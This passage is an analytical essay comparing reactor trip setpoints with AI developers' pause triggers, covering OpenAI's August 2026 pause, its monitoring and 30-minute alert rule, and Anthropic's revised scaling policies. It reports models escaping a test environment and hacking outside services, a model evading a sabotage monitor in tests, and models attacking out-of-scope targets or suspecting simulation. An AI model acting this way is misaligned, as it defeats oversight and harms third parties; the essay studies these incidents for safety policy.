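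More tests of this kind might still miss a fault like the one at Browns Ferry. Chu and colleagues note that a digital system can give completely different results under different operating conditions. A pump controller might respond correctly to every simulated pressure and flow but lock up when its network is busy. Testers have to simulate heavy network traffic, lost data and unexpected restarts as well as reactor accidents.

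The 19 trips in eight years also do not show what digital equipment has cost overall. At $1.3 million each, they come to about $3 million a year for the whole fleet, but some of them replaced trips that older equipment would have caused. Feedwater controls contributed to almost five trips a year among those that Quinn and colleagues reviewed. If digital controls prevented half that many, they would roughly offset the trips that digital failures cause. Without a comparison of similar plants with old and new equipment, nobody can say whether they have.

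Plants can keep many of the benefits without the shared networks that caused these two shutdowns. At Hatch, staff wanted to see chemical and diagnostic data on an office computer, which requires data to flow out of the control system but not back in. Krebs reports that the connection worked in both directions. A one-way link would have let staff see the data without allowing the restart to reset the control system.

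Two-way links also create a security risk, since an attacker might be able to deliberately cause a shutdown like the one the engineer at Hatch caused by accident. In May 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that TVA's corporate network was connected to systems that controlled power production. It warned that attackers could use weaknesses in the corporate network to disrupt those systems.

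## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

Several AI developers have adopted safety frameworks that work somewhat like a reactor's trip settings. The developer lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and commits in advance to add safeguards or stop work if a model reaches a threshold. A pause trigger is a condition of this kind that requires the developer to stop or slow training, internal use or release.

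In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused part of its training for safety reasons. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never done so before. The company was responding to a security breach in July and, separately, to tests suggesting that a new model called Astra might have become dangerously good at hacking.

### From the July breach to the September release

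In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

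Astra had no part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the model's behaviour. The large run restarted on 28 August.

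On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

| Work that OpenAI paused | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | July breach | Resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | July breach | Resumed after two weeks |
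| Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical capability | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Safeguards and evidence of good behaviour not yet sufficient | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No separate reason given | Still on hold on 1 September |

### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified the safeguards and security standards for that level.

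A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accordingly described the slowdown as required by the framework. However, "cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than a forecast, so OpenAI arguably acted earlier than it had to.

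The pause also covered less work than a strict reader of the framework might have expected. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards are for the High level, and it contains no standard for the Critical level. If OpenAI had firmly classed Astra as Critical on 7 August, the rule would have required it to halt all further development until it specified a Critical standard. OpenAI instead let Astra work continue wherever it met the new controls, which were already in place by the time the company announced a firm finding.

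OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the July breach was closer to an operator's manual trip than to an automatic one, because the framework did not require it. When safeguards seem to be failing, the framework only requires the company to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The company's public statements left this distinction partly unclear. Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* said the two-week pause had followed the breach and was meant to harden the training systems.

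### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company that wants to continue must show that its model is below the threshold. This resembles fail-safe design, in which a lost signal leads to a shutdown.

The main argument for such a rule is that tests can prove an ability more easily than its absence. The framework treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser through previously unknown flaws. A 24-hour test would have recorded a failure. That version of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, but Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours.

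The burden of proof also affects how well a company tests. A company that must stay paused until tests rule out a danger has a reason to test thoroughly, because weak testing prolongs the pause. If it has to pause only after tests prove the danger, weak testing delays the pause instead.

OpenAI announced its firm finding 25 days after the first warning, when the largest run had already restarted and release was two days away. Waiting for that finding could have left Astra without the additional controls for most of August.

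The phrase "cannot rule out" is imprecise because it could describe a 60% chance that a model is Critical or a 2% chance. It may also come to fit every new model as older tests become too easy. Even at the lowest reasoning effort, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. If every new model gets full marks on a test, the test cannot show that any of them is below the threshold. The alarm would then always be on, and staff might learn to work around it, as operators do with safety systems that trip too often.

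Whether a weak suspicion justifies a pause depends on what the pause costs and how likely harm is without it. The earlier rule was to shut down when p > C / (C + L), where p is the probability of real danger, C the cost of a false shutdown and L the loss that a shutdown would prevent. For an AI model, p combines two uncertainties:

p = chance that the model is Critical × chance that continuing would then cause severe harm.

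OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table assumes that the loss would be $200 billion and that a pause would prevent all of it. It uses hypothetical costs and chances of harm to show how likely it must be that the model is Critical before a pause is worthwhile.

| Cost of the pause | If a Critical model has a 1% chance of causing severe harm | If it has a 10% chance |
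|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 5% |
| $10 billion | Never worthwhile | 48% |

A trigger as sensitive as "cannot rule out" therefore makes most sense when the pause disrupts little work or the danger is severe. OpenAI limited the disruption by stopping only the work that lacked sufficient safeguards. Stopping all of a company's training would need stronger evidence, unless continuing was much more dangerous.

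### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI applied a similar default to individual training runs. Its monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at each token it produces (a word or part of one). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

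The monitoring covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra.

Stopping one run is much less disruptive than stopping all of a company's training, so it makes sense to do it on weaker evidence. Alarms can be worth acting on even when most are false, as in the earlier detector example.

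However, the rule is slow compared with a reactor's control rods, which drop within seconds. The alert and the investigation could together take an hour, and the activity can continue throughout. OpenAI could instead pause a run first and investigate afterwards, which would halve the delay but interrupt more legitimate research. The monitor on the released version of Astra can already pause or end a customer's conversation automatically.

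The rule also depends on researchers, who help decide whether an alert is false and may want the run to continue because a pause may delay their own work. Involving the safety and security teams should help, as would a later review of every alert that staff dismissed.

### What OpenAI has published about false alarms

OpenAI does not say in its August and September announcements how many urgent alerts its teams have received, how many were false or how many led to a pause. *Path to Astra* warns customers that the safeguards may sometimes stop legitimate work, but it gives no rate.

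The system card comes closest to giving a false-alarm rate for the 30-minute rule. OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and level 4 means that an action appears to be part of a broader harmful plan. Apart from artificial tests of the monitor, every level 4 alert so far has been a false positive, but the card does not give the number of these alerts. The grades are also separate from the priority ratings that determine whether to page the security team, so they do not show the rule's false-alarm rate.

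According to an article in SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier version of the monitor checked tens of millions of coding sessions by AI agents inside OpenAI over five months. It produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate each one. No real session triggered the highest alert level.

OpenAI later simulated how Astra would handle 54,218 past coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of them at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None reached level 4. The card does not separate these alerts into real problems and false alarms.

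There is more evidence about missed alarms. OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage copies of the company's internal systems during ordinary coding work and to hide the sabotage. Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority rating that would have paged the security team. It almost never evaded another monitor, which OpenAI had designed to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms.

This looks like the tradeoff in choosing a setpoint, although OpenAI had also tailored the more sensitive monitor to the test. Lowering the threshold for a top-priority alert would probably catch more sabotage but also page the teams for more false alarms. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's threshold is sensible without knowing the false-alarm rate.

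### What the pause cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July breach, a separate expense from the pause, probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The most specific figure is for monitoring, which uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the monitored inference (running a model to produce output). The share varies widely between tasks and applies only to inference that is monitored. If monitored inference were half of OpenAI's computing, the overhead would equal about 10% of the total.

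Monitoring also continues after a pause ends. On $1 billion of monitored computing a year, it would cost about $200 million. OpenAI is paying for this instead of charging customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

The loss from the delay is harder to estimate, because OpenAI could use its computers for other work, whereas a reactor that has tripped produces no electricity to sell. Smaller training runs, safety tests and product work continued. The loss was therefore the difference between what the paused runs would have been worth and what the work done instead was worth.

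The largest run was on hold for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the pause delayed Astra's release, because the company had not announced a date. A delay could also help competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down.

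### Praise, criticism and self-assessment

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. According to The Next Web, she argued that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. How OpenAI handled its largest run fits that advice better than the two-week pause does, because the company said in advance that it would delay the run until it had more evidence.

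Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI's willingness to pause but thought the company misunderstood the underlying problem. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely watching what AI agents do is a basic part of running them. On this view, OpenAI was fixing a weakness it should have found earlier.

Some of the criticism predates the pause. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high, and that it was unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse.

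The second objection became important in August. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI therefore had to define its stricter security requirements while the work was on hold, and had a commercial reason to choose ones it could meet quickly. The Babcock and Wilcox owners had no such choice, because the NRC's requirements predated their application.

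OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and make the final decision. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Outside organisations tested Astra and supplied evidence, but none could keep the pause in place.

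A developer has a commercial reason to find that its model is below a threshold, so OpenAI's finding that Astra was above it is more credible than the opposite finding would have been. The decisions to restart training and release the model deserve more scrutiny because they served the company's interests.

OpenAI published much more evidence for the release than for the restart. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside teams looked for ways to bypass the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. For the restart, the company said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

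### Whether it was a false alarm

The warning of 7 August would have been spurious if Astra had been below the Critical threshold. OpenAI's later finding suggests that Astra was not below it, but the published evidence leaves some doubt. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, while OpenAI's experts describe successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra could attack other browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one set of tests.

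A correct warning can still lead to an unneeded pause, just as a reactor can trip on an accurate high-pressure reading when the pressure was about to fall anyway. The pause was unneeded if the work could have continued without causing serious harm. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause.

In one test, OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking problems and planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets in more than half of the runs, while Astra never did. This might suggest that Astra was safe to keep training, but it does not show what an earlier version of Astra would have done, because OpenAI had strengthened its training against such behaviour during the summer.

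The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra would still go out of bounds in some conditions. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions more clearly ruled it out, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Even so, the results are a good reason to isolate such a model before training it further.

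The case for the two-week pause is stronger, because the July breach had shown that OpenAI's research systems could not reliably contain its models. The company later tested the safeguards on its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If so, the weakness was in the research systems, and it made sense to pause research while leaving products running.

OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing what it found when it reviewed each paused workload. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. A workload that needed no changes was probably safe to leave running, so counting those would give a rough estimate of how much of the pause was unnecessary.

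## Commercial pressure on AI pause thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI paused training in August 2026 under a framework that it had written itself and could change. That February, Anthropic had rewritten its own policy and given up a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Both companies have made competition a reason to relax their rules. It is harder to establish whether they were also protecting their income, because a developer that cared only about safety might also hesitate to stop alone.

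### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

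Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its ability to build them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's tests had a margin, like the gap between a reactor's trip setpoint and the limit it protects. The company measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still have less than two-thirds of the effective compute of a dangerous model.

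Anthropic planned for false alarms and accepted that they would interrupt training. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training and investigate whether the test had been too conservative. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy with its board's approval before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.

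Anthropic's one exception was that it might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state seemed about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Ordinary commercial competition did not qualify for this exception.

### How the thresholds changed in 2024 and 2025

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, gives the company's reasons for its early revisions.

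| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold margin | The science could not yet support a precise margin |
| October 2024 | Moved routine testing from every three months to every six | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests |
| October 2024 | Made early signs of self-copying a prompt for more testing, not for ASL-3 safeguards | The abilities first listed did not need those safeguards |
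| March 2025 | Stopped promising to define each level's tests one level ahead | Capabilities do not fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk |

Some of these changes came from experience. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A longer interval was a reasonable response.

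Anthropic's reason for dropping the margin is weaker. It found that it could not measure the margin with confidence, but in a reactor, larger instrument errors call for a larger allowance between the setpoint and the safety limit. In place of the margin, Anthropic required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This requirement could be stricter or looser than a sixfold margin, depending on who judged the case.

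Anthropic also widened its exception for competitors. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces the wider wording to the policy's second version. The promise to pause had therefore depended on rivals' behaviour since October 2024, although few people seem to have read it that way.

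The change to the security standard took effect in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company's conduct that month. Some evidence suggests that time pressure mattered. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people thought the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access. He considers that "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Anthropic's published reason for the change was about the threat, not the timetable. Both may be true, but a company willing to delay its next model would have had more time.

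### The precautionary alarm of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. OpenAI's later "cannot rule out" finding about Astra also put the burden of proof on showing that the model was below the threshold.

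The safeguards targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Smaller models called classifiers screened users' questions and Claude's answers, and blocked a narrow range of weapons information. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give staff time to notice.

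Anthropic could act on weak evidence because it did not have to stop training or delay the release. The classifiers did block some legitimate questions and add what the company called moderate computing costs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the safeguards were ready in time because preparations had begun before any model needed them. Without that preparation, the same uncertainty could have forced a delay.

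Nobody yet knows whether the alarm was false. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic could not show that the risk was low either. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not confidently say they were safe, and the slower laboratory studies took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time the studies finished.

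The activation is the best evidence that the policy influenced the company. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy of this kind. Commercial pressure would have favoured doing less. However, the activation shows only that Anthropic would accept a moderate cost on uncertain evidence, and a pause in training would have cost far more.

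### Dropping the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what the company thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version kept the safeguards already in use but dropped the general promise to pause.

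Anthropic kept a promise to delay development or release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

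Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. The company can therefore continue when it is uncertain about its rivals, whereas in 2025 it had to add safeguards when it was uncertain about a model.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

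Karnofsky says that under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because it would have required a pause or slowdown. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" inside the company, though Karnofsky does not think it led to any unreasonable decisions. INPO had a similar fear about counting manual trips, since penalizing people for raising an alarm gives them a reason not to raise it.

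In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that a real pause would have sent a more credible warning than any report. They became more positive because they doubted that Anthropic would have paused anyway. They thought that keeping the old promise and then invoking its exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred that Anthropic change the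 promise openly and publish regular reports on its models' risks.

### Whether commercial pressure caused the change

Anthropic named competition as one reason for easing its safety restrictions. Its statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

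These remarks do not show that Anthropic acted to protect its sales, since a charity with no revenue could make the same argument about careless rivals. Karnofsky's account comes closer, because it shows that staff knew how a threshold decision could harm the company and felt pressure over it. But it is one person's recollection, from someone who wanted the change, and the damage Karnofsky feared included harm to the company's safety work.

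The timing is suggestive but weak evidence. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the threshold then called AI R&D-4. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year. Crossing AI R&D-4 also would have required a written safety case and security that Anthropic already had in place, not necessarily a pause.

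In April 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, goes slightly further by stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no promise applied, but it does not make this a pause trigger.

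Version 3.4 also rewrote the research threshold. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 each year, doubling its speed would multiply effective compute by 81 each year. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace the same, Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, because the trend might continue.

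That definition of runaway progress is coherent, but it makes a warning less likely when AI has already taken over much of the work. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define. The published reasons for the change concern what the threshold means, and they do not show that a particular release depended on it.

Criticism of Anthropic grew again as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and that the organisers also cited the dropped promise. Anthropic's defence of dropping it was still the one it had given in February, that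 pausing alone could leave less careful developers in front. The statement shows how much trust the company had lost, but neither the number nor the fame of its signatories can establish why Anthropic changed its policy.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

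OpenAI's reasoning, like Anthropic's, is that its own strict safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. Critics see a loophole because OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards are met. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it can relax them, but that limit falls if the rival weakens its own. For example, if safeguards are scored out of ten and a rival releases a system at 5, OpenAI could drop from 9 to 6. If the rival then fell to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4.

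The clause makes competition an explicit reason for weaker safeguards, but it does not show that OpenAI has weakened any for that reason. The August 2026 pause was a move toward more caution. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, and whether it keeps the clause or makes the conditions easier to meet will be better evidence of commercial influence than the 2025 wording.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is also less sensitive than Anthropic's. One way to reach Critical is for progress to run at five times its earlier speed for several months, whereas Anthropic looks for a doubling. At that speed, six months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress before OpenAI's condition was met.

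In December 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight contained conditions for halting development, but those of Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere did not. A developer that paused then would have had no assurance from these four competitors that they would ever do the same.

### What a false alarm could cost

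Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of what a needless pause could cost a leading company. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), based on a filing of 2 November, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue therefore averaged about $185 million a day.

Customers would go on paying for existing models during a training pause, and Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to keep those models available. A pause would still cost money because computers would stand idle, the next model would arrive late, and some customers would leave for a rival.

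Revenue plus the operating loss gives total operating costs of about $17.6 billion for the quarter, or $191 million a day. If 30% of this pays for the computing that the pause affects, and half of that computing has no other good use, the pause would waste about $29 million a day. Finding other work for more of the computers would reduce the waste.

Suppose the delayed model accounts for 25% of the company's growth. At a growth rate of 47% a quarter, delaying that share by two weeks would reduce revenue over the following quarter by about 1.5%, or $250 million. The table also assumes that the company loses 0.5% of its sales to rivals for a year after a two-week pause, and 3% after a three-month pause.

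| Cost of a false alarm | Two weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | $400 million | $2.6 billion |
| Delayed release | $250 million | $1.5 billion |
| Customers lost to rivals | $340 million | $2.0 billion |
| Total | About $1.0 billion | About $6.1 billion |

These estimates are illustrative, because the filing figures do not show how much computing a pause would idle or how customers would respond. The last two costs may overlap, and lost revenue overstates lost profit. The two-week total is well under the $2.6 billion the company takes in over the same period, but nearly 800 times the estimated cost of a reactor trip.

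The cost could rise. The filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $245 million a day, whether or not the company needed the machines. In 2023 Anthropic promised to plan its finances around a possible pause. The governance commitments in version 3.0 do not include that promise, and large fixed contracts would make such a promise harder to keep.

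### Why competition raises the threshold

Some of the revenue a company loses by pausing goes to its rivals. If a customer switches to another AI developer, the company that paused loses the whole sale, but society loses little. In the two-week example, leaving out the $340 million in lost customers reduces the cost from $990 million to $650 million.

A company may bear only part of the harm its model causes. If an accident did $200 billion of damage and the developer paid $20 billion before it went bankrupt or reached the limit of its liability, other people would bear the rest. A pause by one company may also prevent only part of the harm, because a rival may build the same thing.

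The next table applies the earlier decision rule to the two-week pause. The threshold is the chance of severe harm above which a pause is worthwhile.

| Whose costs count, and what the pause achieves | Cost of a false alarm | Harm counted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's, if the pause prevents all the harm | $0.65 billion | $200 billion | 0.3% |
| The company's, if it counts all the harm | $0.99 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% |
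| The company's, if it counts a tenth of the harm | $0.99 billion | $20 billion | 4.7% |
| Society's, if the pause prevents a tenth of the harm | $0.65 billion | $20 billion | 3.1% |
| The company's, if both reductions apply | $0.99 billion | $2 billion | 33% |

Losing customers alone raises a company's pause threshold by only about half. Harm that the company does not pay for raises it more. With both effects, the company would keep training until the chance of severe harm reached one in three, about 100 times the threshold that would be best for society if all developers stopped.

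The fourth row supports part of Anthropic's argument. If rivals would cause most of the harm anyway, even a decision-maker who cared about everyone would demand stronger evidence before stopping one company. But that decision-maker's threshold is still only a tenth of the company's own, so the collective problem can justify some relaxation, but not as much as a company would choose for itself.

Whether a company should pause alone depends largely on how much harm that would prevent, and a company that wants to continue has an interest in estimating that it would prevent little. Williams and Freund think a pause might move others to act, which would make it more valuable. Karnofsky expects that a pause without clear evidence of danger would look like crying wolf. OpenAI's pause was too short and too recent to settle the question.

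### Outside auditors

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. The companies were therefore due to choose their auditors before knowing the standards.

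An auditor can make it harder for a company to misreport a test or ignore its own rule, which would help with the pressure Karnofsky describes. An audit would not change the threshold, because an auditor who checks compliance has to accept the rule the company wrote. Anthropic already plans roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether it followed its procedures.

Anthropic's separate reviews of risk reports can go further. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, which asks them to publish their disagreements within 30 days of receiving a report. The policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Williams and Freund conclude that in the meantime Anthropic will be assessing its own work. Reviewers also cannot order a pause, since the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy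 make the final decision in most cases.

Outside review is still useful because a reviewer with access to the full evidence could correct an AI company's estimates, as the NRC's contractor did for the Babcock and Wilcox owners. This holds as long as the company does not choose reviewers who depend on it for future work.

### Thresholds set by others, and joint pauses

An outside body could set a threshold using society's losses instead of the company's. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. In the example above, using society's losses could lower the threshold from 33% to 3.1% for one company, and to 0.3% if the body could stop every developer that posed the same danger.

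California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them define their own thresholds. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The European Union's code of practice calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. That should make it easier to see when a company has moved a threshold, but not whether the threshold was right.

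A regulator would also make mistakes. It would know less than the developers about their models, and it might give too little weight to the losses from a false alarm because it would not bear them. It could reduce both problems by reviewing the developers' analyses against criteria fixed beforehand, as the NRC did with the Babcock and Wilcox setpoint.

Companies could instead agree to pause together. None would then lose customers to the others, and the pause would prevent more of the harm. In the example, a joint pause would lower a company's pause threshold from 33% to 3.1%, even if the company still counted only a tenth of the harm.

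Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a step in this direction, but if two companies each promise to slow down only after seeing strong evidence that the other has, both can keep training without breaking their promises. To slow down together, they would need a common starting date and a way to check each other's work.

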